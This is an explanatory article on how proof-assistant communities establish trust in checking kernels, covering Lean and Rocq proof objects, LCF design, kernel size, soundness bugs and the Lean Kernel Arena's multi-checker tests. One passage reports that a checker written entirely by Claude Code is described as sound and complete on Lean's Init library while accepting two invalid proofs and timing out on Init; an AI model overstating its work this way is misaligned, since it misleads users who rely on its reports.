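# How Proof-Assistant Communities Establish Trust in Their Checking Kernels

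## What a checking kernel is and what has to be trusted

A proof assistant is a program in which people, and now AI systems, write mathematical proofs in a language precise enough for a machine to check. Well-known examples are Lean, Rocq (called Coq until 2025), Isabelle and HOL Light. Mathematicians use them to check theorems, and engineers use them to prove that a compiler or an operating system meets its specification. In each one, a comparatively small part called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. The rest of the program can be large, experimental and full of bugs without causing a false theorem to be accepted, as long as every proof must pass a kernel that works correctly.

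### From script to proof object

Hardly anyone writes for the kernel directly. The author writes a script, and other software turns it into something the kernel can read. Here is a short Lean script for the statement "if p and q both hold, then q and p both hold":

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := by
  apply And.intro
  case left => exact And.right h
  case right => exact And.left h
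```

`Prop` is the type of propositions, `∧` means "and", and `h` names the assumption that p and q hold. The lines after `by` are tactics, which are commands to programs that construct proofs. The first tactic splits the goal into two halves, and the other two each prove one half.

Lean's reference manual sets out what happens next. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, macros replace shorthand with more basic syntax, and a large program called the elaborator runs the tactics and fills in whatever the author left out. The outcome is one expression in Lean's core language, the proof object. For the script above it looks like this, lightly simplified and with the arguments that Lean normally hides:

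```
fun (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) =>
  And.intro q p (And.right p q h) (And.left p q h)
```

The kernel checks only this expression, not the tactics that produced it. A tactic can be as complicated as its author likes, and if it is wrong, the kernel rejects the expression it produces. Rocq divides the work in the same way. According to *Core language*, the chapter of its manual on the kernel, tactics build a proof term piece by piece and the kernel verifies the result.

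### What the checker does with it

The method depends on treating a proposition as a type, meaning a kind of data. Lean's tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, explains the idea. Just as 0, 1 and 2 belong to the type of natural numbers, the proofs of p ∧ q belong to the type p ∧ q. An implication is a type of functions, so a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. An expression proves a statement if it has that statement as its type, so the kernel that checks proofs is a type checker.

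*Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own checker, gives the rules. They apply to `and_flip` as follows.

1. The kernel confirms that the claimed statement, "for all p and q, p ∧ q implies q ∧ p", is a well-formed proposition, and that no earlier theorem has taken the name.
2. The proof object begins with `fun`, so it is a function. The kernel treats p and q as arbitrary propositions and `h` as an arbitrary proof of p ∧ q, notes those types, and goes into the body.
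3. The body begins with `And.intro`. The kernel looks up the type on record for that name: given propositions a and b, a proof of a and a proof of b yield a proof of a ∧ b. The proof object supplies q for a and p for b. The kernel therefore requires a proof of q next, followed by a proof of p.
4. Where it requires a proof of q it finds `And.right p q h`. On record, `And.right` turns a proof of a ∧ b into a proof of b. Since `h` has type p ∧ q, the result has type q, which matches.
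5. By the same kind of lookup, `And.left p q h` has type p, which matches too.
6. The body therefore has type q ∧ p, and the whole function has the type "for all p and q, p ∧ q implies q ∧ p". The kernel compares this with the claimed statement, finds them equal, and adds `and_flip` to the accepted theorems.

If the author had swapped `And.right` and `And.left`, step 4 would have failed, because the kernel would have found a proof of p where it needed a proof of q.

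In this example the kernel only compared identical expressions, but often the two expressions look different. Suppose a user defines `plusOne` as the function that adds 1, and then claims that `plusOne n` equals the successor of n. To accept a proof that the two sides are simply the same, the kernel has to unfold the definition and calculate. Doing this naively is too slow for real proof libraries, so kernels cache results, choose carefully which definition to unfold first, and may use a separate library for arithmetic on large numbers. In *What is a formal proof?*, published on Mathematics and Computation, the mathematician Andrej Bauer argues that stored proof terms are not complete derivations, because large parts of the equality reasoning are missing and the checker reconstructs them as it runs. The code that does this reconstruction can contain bugs.

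### Storing the proof or protecting the theorem

Isabelle and HOL Light use a different design, which began as a way to save memory. *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture* (Paulson, 2022) reports that in 1972 Robin Milner's proof assistant, Stanford LCF, ran on a machine that could address little more than 1 MB of memory, which proof objects easily filled. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs.

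In the LCF architecture, a theorem is a value of a special type, usually called `thm`, in a programming language such as ML. Only the kernel's own functions can create values of that type, and each function carries out one rule of the logic. The language's type checker rejects any other code that constructs a `thm` directly. *Computational Logic* (2017) gives the example of the rule for "and", whose function takes a theorem that φ follows from some assumptions and a theorem that ψ follows from some assumptions, and returns the theorem that φ ∧ ψ follows from all of those assumptions combined.

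In such a system the proof of `and_flip` is a run of five function calls:

- Assume p ∧ q. This gives the theorem that p ∧ q follows from p ∧ q.
- Take the right half, which gives the theorem that q follows from p ∧ q.
- Take the left half, which gives the theorem that p follows from p ∧ q.
- Apply the rule for "and" to those two results. Now q ∧ p follows from p ∧ q.
- Discharge the assumption. The theorem "p ∧ q implies q ∧ p" stands with no assumptions.

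The last value stays in memory and the steps that led to it need not.

The two designs require trust in different components. If the assistant stores proof objects, a sceptic can write a new checker, run it on them, and trust only that checker and the logic. An LCF system normally produces no proof object, as Paulson acknowledges, so the sceptic has to trust the kernel that checked the proof and the ML implementation that protects the type `thm`.

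People disagree about how much this matters. In the comments below Bauer's post, Günter Rote argued for proof objects because, if a simple verifier accepts one, that particular proof is fine however buggy the system that produced it. Bauer answered that carrying out a step of calculation is exactly as hard as verifying that someone else carried it out correctly, so a checker of complete derivations would be no simpler than an LCF kernel. In his view, the added confidence comes from a second implementation of the kernel. Both men get their confidence from a separately written program that reaches the same result, so their positions are closer than they sound. Stored proof objects make it much easier for an outsider to supply that program.

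Neither design protects against a mistake in the kernel itself. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, a page from a university course, points out that one wrong inference function breaks an LCF kernel and a wrong checker breaks a system with proof objects. Paulson's early paper *Isabelle* records that, in practice, LCF users found a serious bug every year or so.

### Logic, program and statement

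People who ask whether they can rely on a machine-checked theorem are usually asking three questions at once, and the answers need different evidence.

One thing that has to be trusted is that the logic is consistent, meaning that its rules cannot prove a contradiction. In Lean, this means that nobody can construct a proof of the proposition `False` without adding axioms. Testing the code cannot settle whether the logic is consistent, because consistency is a property of the rules on paper. A user can also make the logic inconsistent with a one-line axiom. The Lean tutorial declares an axiom that `False` has a proof and derives 1 = 0 from it, and a kernel that works as designed accepts the derivation.

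Another question is whether the kernel program correctly implements that logic. Even if the logic is consistent, the kernel can have a soundness bug, a fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Other problems are less serious. Lean's developers acknowledge in the reference manual that carefully crafted input can make the type checker run forever. The user then never gets a result, but the checker doesn't accept a false theorem.

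Even when the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement may not mean what its reader thinks. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* takes the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd and replaces "greater than 2" with "equal to 4". No prime equals 4, so the theorem is vacuously true and the kernel accepts it. The Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a subtler example, a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

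The difficulty grows with advanced theorems, and even a perfect kernel would not help with it. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement in Lean depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. About 38 of the 290 results that OpenAI published with Lean code in October 2026 came with code that does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

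### Why one proof of False is enough

`False` is a proposition with no proofs, and Lean's only rule for using it is that anything follows from a proof of `False`. The rule is legitimate, and ordinary proofs often use it, for instance to dismiss a case whose assumptions contradict each other. Lean also defines "not s" as "s implies `False`".

Suppose a soundness bug in the kernel lets through a proof of one false statement s. If anyone can prove "not s" by normal means, applying that proof to the bogus one yields a proof of `False`. One more step, using the rule for `False`, proves 1 = 0, any open conjecture, or the negation of that conjecture. The rule applies in every subject, so a bug in how the kernel handles an exotic data type can lead to bogus proofs in number theory, even if number theorists never use that type.

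Theorems that people proved honestly before the discovery of the kernel's flaw do not become false. But until a repaired kernel has checked them again, the original kernel's acceptance is no longer a reason to believe any of them.

### The trusted base, layer by layer

The trusted base is everything that must be correct for an accepted theorem to really be a theorem. *Type Checking in Lean 4* reproduces a list of what it includes for Lean, by Mario Carneiro, who has written a detailed account of Lean's type theory. The list runs from the soundness of the logic down to the operating system, firmware and hardware. The table shows the layers a proof depends on and the kind of evidence that bears on each.

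| Layer | What could go wrong | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and axioms | The rules, or an added axiom, allow a proof of `False` | Mathematical analysis of the rules; a printout of the axioms behind each theorem |
| Kernel program | The code departs from the rules | Reading the code; independent checkers; a machine-checked proof of the checker; the record of bugs; deliberate attack |
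| Route to the kernel | Code inside a proof file slips in a theorem that the kernel never checked | Re-checking the exported proof out of reach of that code |
| Compiler, runtime and libraries | The running program differs from its source code | Control of the compiled binary; checkers written in other languages |
| Operating system and hardware | The machine miscalculates | Repeating the check on different machines |
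| Display of the statement | Custom notation or look-alike characters hide what the theorem says | Printing the statement from a separate program |
| Meaning of the statement | The definitions miss the intended concept | People reading the definitions |

An independent checker written in another language is worth the effort because it replaces the kernel code, the compiler and often the number library together. It does not change the logic or the statement, so both still have to be trusted.

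The compiler row needs a qualification for Lean, which has its own compiler for programs that users write in it. The only compiler an ordinary proof depends on is the one that compiled the kernel. But some tactics save time by running compiled code and having the kernel accept the result without checking it. Proofs that use these tactics also depend on the Lean compiler, and Lean marks them by listing an extra axiom.

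Lean's developers recommend different checks depending on whether a proof is an honest attempt or a possibly malicious one. For everyday honest work, they consider two blue check marks beside the theorem in the editor enough. The marks still appear if an earlier lemma has a gap filled with the placeholder `sorry`, so a more careful reader has Lean print the axioms, which exposes the gap. The tool lean4checker replays the stored proofs through the kernel and catches theorems that code added unchecked.

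Against malicious proofs the developers recommend a tool called comparator. The user writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, exports it, and confirms outside the sandbox that the checkers accept it and that it proves the statement in the trusted file. Even then, the developers list assumptions that remain:

- the logic is sound
- comparator and its sandbox work
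- no single bug affects all the checkers at once
- the trusted file states the right theorem.

The stricter checks are justified. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security firm Trail of Bits, includes a screenshot of the blue check marks beside a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug that allowed this affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category, and such proofs are now too long for people to read. One that an Anthropic researcher announced in November 2026 is roughly 17 million lines long, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Some AI safety proposals depend just as heavily on a checker. In guaranteed-safe AI, for example, a verifier would certify an AI system against a model of the world and a safety specification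 before anyone relied on the system.

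## Reading the code: small kernels and the de Bruijn criterion

The most direct way to check whether a kernel is correct is to read its source code. Nobody can properly read a very large program, so designers of proof assistants have long tried to keep the part that people must read short.

### From Automath to Barendregt's wording

The idea comes from N. G. de Bruijn, a Dutch mathematician who began the Automath project in Eindhoven in the late 1960s. Automath combined a language for writing mathematics in complete detail with a program that checked the result. Its users had no tactics and wrote the low-level proofs themselves. They still formalised the real numbers, as Paulson mentions in *50 years of proof assistants* (2025).

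The logician Henk Barendregt named the de Bruijn criterion in 1997, in *The Impact of the Lambda Calculus in Logic and Computer Science*. He asked why anyone should believe a complicated computer system's claim that a statement is correct, when the system may contain errors. *On Kernel Size*, a short web note, reproduces his answer, which he credits to de Bruijn. Proof objects should be public and in a format that a reasonably simple program can check, and a person should be able to verify that program "by hand".

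Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk later gave a looser definition, which Paulson quotes. A system meets it if a small program could independently check its proofs. The program need not exist yet, and the definition no longer mentions verification by hand. Neither version gives a number for "small" or "simple".

Both versions concern the program that re-checks the proof, which need not be the assistant's own kernel. An assistant with a 20,000-line kernel can therefore meet the criterion if its proof objects are available and a much smaller program can check them. But people often use the term for any design with a small trusted core. Wiedijk's grant proposal *Proof Checking the Proof Checker* counts HOL Light and Isabelle among the systems that satisfy the criterion. Paulson disagrees and calls LCF an alternative to the criterion, because an LCF system normally gives the sceptic nothing to re-check.

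### How long real kernels are

The most careful count comes from *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003), which describes an experiment in making a checker for proof-carrying code as small as possible. In proof-carrying code, a stranger sends a program along with a proof that it is safe to run. "Safe" here meant that the program never executes an illegal instruction or accesses memory outside a permitted range. The recipient trusts neither the stranger nor the program, and so relies on the checker to establish that the program is safe.

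The researchers counted 2,668 lines of source code, excluding blank lines and comments. The checker itself, written in C, took up 803 of those lines, including 428 for the parser and 167 for type checking. The other 1,865 lines held the axioms and definitions, mostly a description of how the Sparc processor executes instructions. The researchers included them because a wrong definition would lead the checker to verify the wrong theorem.

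The checker also avoids library functions, since an attacker might exploit a bug in one. It makes two calls to the operating system, one to read its input and one to quit if the proof is invalid. Its designers wanted it small enough for people to examine in machine language. Carneiro's later checker, Metamath Zero, takes this aim further.

Figures for the major proof assistants are rougher.

| Program | Lines | Source of the figure | What the count covers |
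|---|---|---|---|
| Appel and colleagues' checker | 2,668 | Appel and colleagues, 2003 | Checker, axioms and definitions, without blanks and comments |
| HOL Light kernel | 700 | Wiedijk, undated, 2006 or later | Method not stated |
| Isabelle kernel | 5,000 | Wiedijk | Method not stated |
| HOL4 kernel | 6,000 | Wiedijk | Method not stated |
| Coq (now Rocq) kernel | 14,000 | Wiedijk | Method not stated |
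| nanoda and lean4lean, independent checkers for Lean | 6,000–8,000 | Van Doorn, 2025 | Includes code for displaying expressions |
| Lean 4's official kernel | about 20,000 | Van Doorn, 2025 | Tentative estimate |

The Lean figures come from a forum thread, *Trusted codebase size*, in which Martin Dvořák (2025) wrote that he had been telling people for years that Lean has a small core, and now they wanted a number. Floris van Doorn replied with the estimates in the table and warned that some of it might be wrong. He also said that the official kernel wasn't designed to be as small as possible, and that the line between kernel and non-kernel code isn't sharp. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's original developer, puts nanoda at under 5,000 lines. Van Doorn's count includes display code, which may explain the difference.

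The table supports only a coarse comparison. Appel's total includes axioms and a processor description that have no counterpart in the other rows, so its 803 lines of C are the fairer comparison with HOL Light's 700 lines. The Coq figure is old, and Rocq's kernel may have changed a good deal since.

### How small is small enough

*On Kernel Size* assumes 20 bugs per thousand lines and estimates that a program can have at most 441 lines to be a candidate for "bug free". This limit is generous, because at that rate a 441-line program would contain almost nine bugs on average. If each line independently has a 2% chance of containing a bug, the chance that a program has no bugs falls to one half at about 34 lines.

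The expected number of bugs depends heavily on the assumed error rate. Wiedijk cites about two bugs per thousand lines for production software and 0.1 for software on NASA's space missions. At the production rate, HOL Light's kernel would have one or two bugs, Coq's would have 28 and Lean's about 40. At NASA's rate, the expected number falls to 0.07 for HOL Light, 1.4 for Coq and 2 for Lean.

Most kernel bugs don't let anyone prove `False`, so these figures overstate the danger. The first browsers that ran Java programs may be a closer analogy, because they also depended on a checker to keep hostile code out. Appel and colleagues cite a finding of one security-relevant bug per 3,000 lines in those browsers. At that rate, a kernel of 20,000 lines would have about seven. The estimates are too crude to predict anything about a particular kernel, but they all suggest that only the shortest kernels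 have much chance of being free of serious errors.

### What the counts leave out

A line count treats all lines as equally hard to understand, which Appel and colleagues admit is crude. It also usually omits the compiler and runtime, even though a proof depends directly on them under some conditions.

For example, Trail of Bits published a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that uses `native_decide`, one of the tactics that have the kernel accept the result of compiled code unchecked. Trail of Bits found a low-level function for extracting part of a string whose compiled code disagreed with its logical definition. For a one-byte piece at an astronomically large position, the logical definition gave the empty string, but the compiled code returned the entire original string. Ordinary evaluation therefore proved that the piece was empty, while `native_decide` proved that it contained text,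 and Fermat's Last Theorem follows from that contradiction.

Trail of Bits says explicitly that this was not a kernel soundness bug. The faulty function was outside the kernel, so reading all 20,000 lines of kernel code would not have revealed it. Dvořák had drawn the same boundary when he excluded `native_decide` from his question about trusted code but included the code that makes its extra axiom appear when a user prints a theorem's axioms.

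### Why kernels grow

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) recounts that Lean's designers wanted a small kernel partly because of periodic reports of soundness bugs in Rocq. Nobody reported a soundness bug in Lean's kernel during the entire release history of Lean 3. For Lean 4, the developers rewrote almost all of the system but kept the old kernel. They extended it, mainly for speed, with arithmetic on large numbers, nested inductive types and primitive projections. These extensions introduced some soundness bugs.

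In Lean's logic, a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number. Represented this way, a million is a million nested successors, and multiplying two numbers of that size would take too many steps to be practical. Lean 4's kernel instead stores numbers compactly and passes the calculation to a library for large integers. A reader of the code has to trust that library and confirm that each shortcut gives the same answer as the logical definition, including in cases such as 3 − 5, which is 0 for Lean's natural numbers.

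Appel and colleagues faced the same problem, because their proofs were full of 32-bit machine instructions. They extended their checker to confirm single facts such as 456 + 25 = 481 by calculating. The extension took 55 lines of C and, by their account, saved millions of lines of axioms. They kept it short by allowing only addition, multiplication and division on 32-bit numbers. By comparison, the rational-number extension in Twelf, the system they used for writing proofs, took 1,950 lines.

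**Nested inductive types.** An inductive type is a type that the user defines by listing the ways to build its members. For each one, the kernel derives a recursor, the rule that lets users define functions on the type and prove things about it by induction. A type is nested if it appears inside another type in its own definition, like a tree whose nodes each hold a list of trees:

```
inductive Tree where
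  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Users find this convenient because all the existing functions on lists work on the branches. The kernel has no direct rule for it. *The Secret Life of Inductive Types* explains that the kernel temporarily turns the definition into a mutual one, meaning several types that refer to each other:

```
mutual
  inductive Tree where
    | node : ListTree → Tree
  inductive ListTree where
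    | nil : ListTree
    | cons : Tree → ListTree → ListTree
end
```

The kernel checks this version, derives the recursors, and then puts `List Tree` back wherever `ListTree` appears. All the important checks happen on the temporary version, so they miss anything the translation loses.

Lean's developers knew that this was a weak point. In the 2024 discussion thread *kernel extension*, Joachim Breitner proposed moving most of the work out of the kernel. Arthur Adjedj, who was extending this code, called inductive types the most complex part of the kernel. He also pointed out that the kernel never type-checks the recursors it derives, so it would add a bad one if a programming mistake produced it. Breitner said that if he had to bet on where a soundness bug would turn up, the handling of mutual inductive types would be high on his list.

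In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a bogus disproof of the Collatz conjecture because the translation of nested types lacked a check, according to de Moura in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Fixing such bugs also adds code. The following month, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) announced another check on inductive definitions, to catch suspicious occurrences that the existing checks could miss.

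Removing nested types from the kernel is difficult. Lean 3 translated them outside the kernel, but Carneiro calls that version buggy and incomplete, and Adjedj suspects that the developers abandoned it because it was slow. Carneiro would love to see nested types leave the kernel, but he objected to one part of Breitner's plan. It would have added new equalities after a type was already in use, and the wrong equalities could make the kernel's calculations run forever.

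**Primitive projections.** A structure bundles several fields, as a point bundles an x and a y coordinate. A primitive projection is a compact expression for one of those fields. For the x coordinate, it holds the name of the structure, the number of the field and the point itself. Without primitive projections, a proof that needs the x coordinate has to call the recursor for points with a function that takes both coordinates and returns the first. Such terms become enormous in abstract algebra, where structures contain other structures many levels deep.

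In exchange, the kernel needs rules for working out the field's type and calculating its value, and it must check that the name is the right one. The independent checker nanoda lacked this check until July 2026, and de Moura's account shows that the omission let it accept a false proof.

Carneiro regards most of Lean 4's additions as abbreviations for things the logic could already express. Two exceptions are nested inductive types and a rule that treats a structure as equal to the one rebuilt from its own fields. Both change the theory enough that his earlier proof of Lean's soundness no longer applies directly. A reader who checks the new code line by line therefore also needs a new mathematical argument that the rules are safe.

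### Whether all of this belongs in the kernel

The Collatz case prompted Paulson to ask whether kernels need features like these. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, posted on his blog Machine Logic in July 2026, he first admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too and may have more. He then complains that systems with proof objects are the ones that seem to put everything into the kernel.

Isabelle and HOL Light handle the tree example differently because their kernels have no rule for inductive types. Code outside the kernel takes an existing type, picks out a set of values that can represent trees, and proves that the set is not empty. A simple kernel rule then creates a new type that corresponds to the set. The outside code also proves the induction and recursion principles as ordinary theorems. If this code contains a mistake, the proof fails and the user gets an error message instead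 of a false theorem. This approach is slower, since the system has to carry out these proofs for every new type and justify long calculations step by step.

Defenders of proof objects can answer with Rote's point that an outsider can re-check a stored proof however large the original kernel is. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* adds that developers can deliberately damage a stored proof to test whether the checker rejects it.

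The original argument for LCF, that it saves memory, is weaker now. The commenter nrds, replying to an article in favour of LCF, pointed out that Lean also stops carrying a theorem's proof around once the kernel has checked it.

Paulson has the stronger argument about what belongs in a kernel, but Lean and Rocq have large kernels mainly because their type theories make calculation and inductive types part of the logic, not because of proof objects. Appel and colleagues' checker also reads proof objects, but it uses higher-order logic, the same family that HOL Light uses, and needs only 167 lines for type checking. Proof objects do give designers some reason to enlarge the kernel, since a stored proof can leave out any calculation that the kernel performs. Appel and colleagues kept their checker simpler by accepting larger proofs.

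The LCF design does not guarantee a tiny kernel either. Wiedijk counted 5,000 lines in Isabelle's kernel and 6,000 in HOL4's, about the size of an independent checker for Lean today.

### Whether the screen shows what the kernel proved

All this reading concerns the program that checks the proof. In the 1990s the computer scientist Randy Pollack asked how anyone comes to believe a machine-checked proof, and he split the problem into two questions. The first is whether the formal proof is a proof of the formal statement, which a simple independent checker can settle. The second is whether the formal statement means what people think it means, and a person has to read the statement to answer that.

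The person, however, reads text that the proof assistant has printed. Wiedijk later introduced the term Pollack-inconsistency for systems in which that text can mislead. Suppose a user sets up a notation that displays the true statement 0 = 0 as 1 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts a proof of 0 = 0, but the reader sees a proof of 1 = 0. Wiedijk's remedy was to make sure that when a system parses a statement it has printed, it gets the original statement back. He found that many proof assistants failed this test.

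In 2022, Paulson imagined a dishonest contractor tampering with the display of formulas to hide gaps in an operating system's verification, but he thought that guarding against this seemed paranoid. Comparator's trusted file now provides a comparable precaution for Lean, and Appel and colleagues had a similar arrangement in 2003. Their axioms and definitions filled 22,270 entries in an internal graph, far too many to read, so they let people read the 1,865 lines of source text and had the checker itself translate that text. This is why the parser makes up more than half of their C code.

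Paulson prefers proofs that people can also read. Mathematicians who don't trust any program can then follow the argument themselves and may notice a wrong definition when the steps don't go as expected. Readability doesn't help much with proofs of several million lines.

### What a careful reader can find

HOL Light's kernel is small enough that a reader can compare each function with the rule it implements. This comparison provides evidence that the kernel is correct, and anyone who knows the logic and the programming language can make it. Few people could do the same for all of Lean's official kernel, but an expert can still tell which parts are the most dangerous, as Breitner and Adjedj did almost two years before the Collatz case.

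Their warning did not prevent the bug, perhaps partly because the fault was a missing check. A missing check is harder to notice than a wrong line, because the reader has to think of the situation in which the kernel would need it. Carneiro similarly argues that soundness bugs tend to be in poorly tested areas because the developer never considered that the error could occur. A reader who learned the system from its developers may well have the same blind spot. Carneiro's remedies are to have someone independently rewrite the checker and to prove the program correct by machine.

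## Several independent checkers for the same proofs

An independently written checker is useful only if it can read the same proofs as the original. Lean has a file format for this, and by late 2026 about three dozen checkers could read it.

### How a second program re-checks a Lean proof

One of these checkers is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Re-checking a theorem with it takes four steps.

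1. Lean builds the project and saves the accepted definitions and theorems in compiled files.
2. A tool called lean4export loads those files and writes out the theorem with everything it depends on, right down to the definition of the natural numbers.
3. nanoda reads the exported text and builds its own copy of each expression.
4. nanoda applies Lean's typing rules to each definition and theorem in turn, using its own code, and prints the axioms that the proof used.

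The export gives every piece of an expression a number, and larger pieces refer to smaller ones by number. The term `And.right p q h` from the `and_flip` proof comes out roughly like this, with the actual syntax simplified:

```
1  constant And.right
2  variable 2          (this is p)
3  apply 1 to 2
4  variable 1          (this is q)
5  apply 3 to 4
6  variable 0          (this is h)
7  apply 5 to 6
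```

Variables are identified by position, counting outwards from the innermost `fun`, a convention that also comes from de Bruijn. The term `And.left p q h` can reuse entries 2, 4 and 6. Exports are still long. In the forum thread *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), James Hanson mentions a basic fact about addition with a one-step proof and a 572-line export.

An export contains only data, so nanoda never runs any code hidden in the source file. The user still has to trust lean4export, because if it wrote out the wrong statement, nanoda would correctly check the wrong theorem. One participant in the thread pointed out that a mistake in the part of a checker that reads the file could also change what a theorem means. Comparator's trusted file guards against this.

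### Rocq, Dedukti and Isabelle

Rocq comes with a separate checking program, coqchk, which type-checks compiled files again without loading tactics or plugins, so it can catch an invalid theorem added by a faulty plugin. But coqchk type-checks by calling functions from Rocq's own kernel, so if the kernel implements a rule incorrectly, coqchk has the same error. Its counterpart in Lean is lean4checker, which also reuses the system's own kernel, rather than nanoda, which is a separate implementation.

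Dedukti, a checker developed mainly at the French research institute Inria, has no fixed logic. Its users supply the logic as declarations and rewrite rules, and translators convert proofs from other systems. A translator for higher-order logic would include a rule like this one:

```
Proof (a implies b)  -->  Proof a -> Proof b
```

This rule turns implications into function types, as they are in Lean. With a full set of such rules, Dedukti can check proofs from HOL Light or Isabelle without using any code from their kernels. However, the user has to trust the rules, because a careless one could make `False` provable. The user also has to confirm that the translated theorem still means the same thing. Rocq and Lean are harder to translate than HOL Light because their type theories have many more built-in equalities.

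Isabelle's developers have long wanted an independent checker, but Isabelle normally stores no proofs for one to read. *Proof Terms for Simply Typed Higher Order Logic* (2000), by Stefan Berghofer and Tobias Nipkow, describes a way to record compressed proof terms, but recording them for large developments takes so much time and memory that users normally leave the option off. Nipkow and Simon Roßkopf later wrote a checker for these terms and proved it correct, although they did this inside Isabelle. Isabelle still has far fewer outside checkers than Lean.

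### The Lean Kernel Arena

The Lean Kernel Arena is a website that runs many checkers on the same exported proofs and publishes the results. Breitner announced it in January 2026 and in February counted five checkers: the official kernel, lean4lean, nanoda, an unfinished Python checker called rpylean, and a deliberately naive one of his own called mini. By 28 November the Arena had 36 entries in 14 programming languages, including COBOL, Fortran and the typesetting language TeX.

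The test suite has 97 invalid proofs that a checker should reject and 150 valid ones that it should accept. Most are tiny files that each test one feature of Lean's logic. The largest is a 5.9 GB export of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library.

Some of the invalid files test whether a checker relies on supplied information that it should derive itself. An export includes the recursor for each inductive type and the recursor's computation rules, and a malicious file can misstate them. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, the Rust checker kiota rederives some of this information instead of relying on the file.

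A checker can decline a test if it lacks the necessary feature, and the Arena also counts crashes and time-outs as declined. The Arena ranks checkers by how many invalid proofs they wrongly accept, and breaks ties by the number of valid proofs they wrongly reject. Speed on Mathlib comes next, followed by the number of declined tests.

| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted (of 97) | Valid proofs rejected (of 150) | Declined (of 247) | Time for Mathlib |
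|---|---|---|---|---|
| nano-lean | 0 | 0 | 0 | 63 seconds |
| official kernel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.7 minutes |
| nanoda | 0 | 0 | 2 | 16.0 minutes |
| kiota | 0 | 0 | 5 | 36.8 minutes |
| con-leche | 0 | 0 | 9 | 17.0 minutes |
| mini | 0 | 0 | 66 | not completed |
| lean4lean | 0 | 7 | 0 | 40.3 minutes |
| vow-lean-kernel | 2 | 1 | 44 | not completed |
| rpylean | 4 | 0 | 2 | 96 seconds |

The times are processor times that the Arena calculates from the number of instructions each program executes.

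Only the first column of results concerns soundness. lean4lean rejects seven valid proofs but accepts no invalid ones. mini declines more than a quarter of the tests and still ranks above lean4lean, because the ranking treats a wrong rejection as worse than a declined test. Even a program that declined every test would rank above lean4lean, so a checker's rank is a poor measure of its usefulness.

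rpylean has the opposite problem. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "rpylean"* records that it got through Mathlib about 21 times faster than the official kernel, but it accepted four invalid proofs. Judging by the test names, one of those files contains forged information about an inductive type and another hijacks a recursor. Speed alone doesn't explain the errors, because nano-lean is faster and answered every test correctly. rpylean's two declined tests were valid proofs that it failed to finish: it crashed on one and ran out of time on the other.

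The test results for vow-lean-kernel don't support all of its author's claims. Paulo Matos, who develops the programming language Vow, had Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code write the entire kernel. The description in Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts" and says it declines whatever it doesn't support. It declined 44 tests, but it also accepted two invalid proofs. The description also says it accepts all of Lean's core `Init` library, but it ran out of time on that library in the Arena's run.

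Eleven entries, including the official kernel, answered all 247 tests correctly. These scores are limited evidence of reliability because developers can download nearly all the tests and fix their programs until they pass. Even if the 97 invalid proofs were a random sample, a checker that wrongly accepts 3% of all invalid proofs would have about a 5% chance of rejecting all 97. Showing with the same confidence that a checker accepts fewer than one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 random invalid proofs.

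### Tests without a right answer

The Arena doesn't score another 30 tests, because either answer is acceptable. On one of them, the official kernel ran out of time, nano-lean accepted the proof, and lean4lean rejected it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "official"* lists two such time-outs.

Many of these disagreements come from how kernels decide whether two expressions are equal. In one group of tests, the official kernel accepts the files labelled "left" and "right" but rejects the file that, judging by its name, combines them. So the kernel can confirm that a equals b and that b equals c, yet fail to confirm that a equals c. This failure is safe because the kernel rejects a true equality rather than accepting a false one. But it means two correct checkers can disagree about a valid proof, so a disagreement isn't always a sign of a soundness bug.

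### What a second checker is worth

The usual argument for re-checking, which Hindustan Times repeats, is that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The benefit of a second checker depends almost entirely on whether that is true.

Suppose two checkers each miss one invalid proof in 1,000. If their failures are independent, the chance that both miss the same proof is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. Now suppose 10% of each checker's misses come from a mistake they share. Out of a million invalid proofs, each checker misses 1,000, and the shared mistake lets 100 of those past both. Each checker's other 900 misses overlap by chance on less than one proof, on average. In total, about 101 invalid proofs get past both checkers.

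| Share of misses with a common cause | Invalid proofs that pass both checkers, per million |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 11 |
| 10% | 101 |
| 50% | 500 |
| All | 1,000 |

Even a small overlap removes most of the benefit. If the overlap is 10%, a third checker that shares the mistake lowers the total only from 101 to 100, so one checker without the mistake helps more than any number of checkers with it.

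These figures also depend on invalid proofs turning up at random. Someone deliberately looking for an invalid proof that passes both checkers needs to find only one shared mistake, and can then use it as often as they like.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

In the 1970s and 1980s, some engineers hoped to make critical software reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote of the outputs. Their reliability estimates often assumed that the versions would fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

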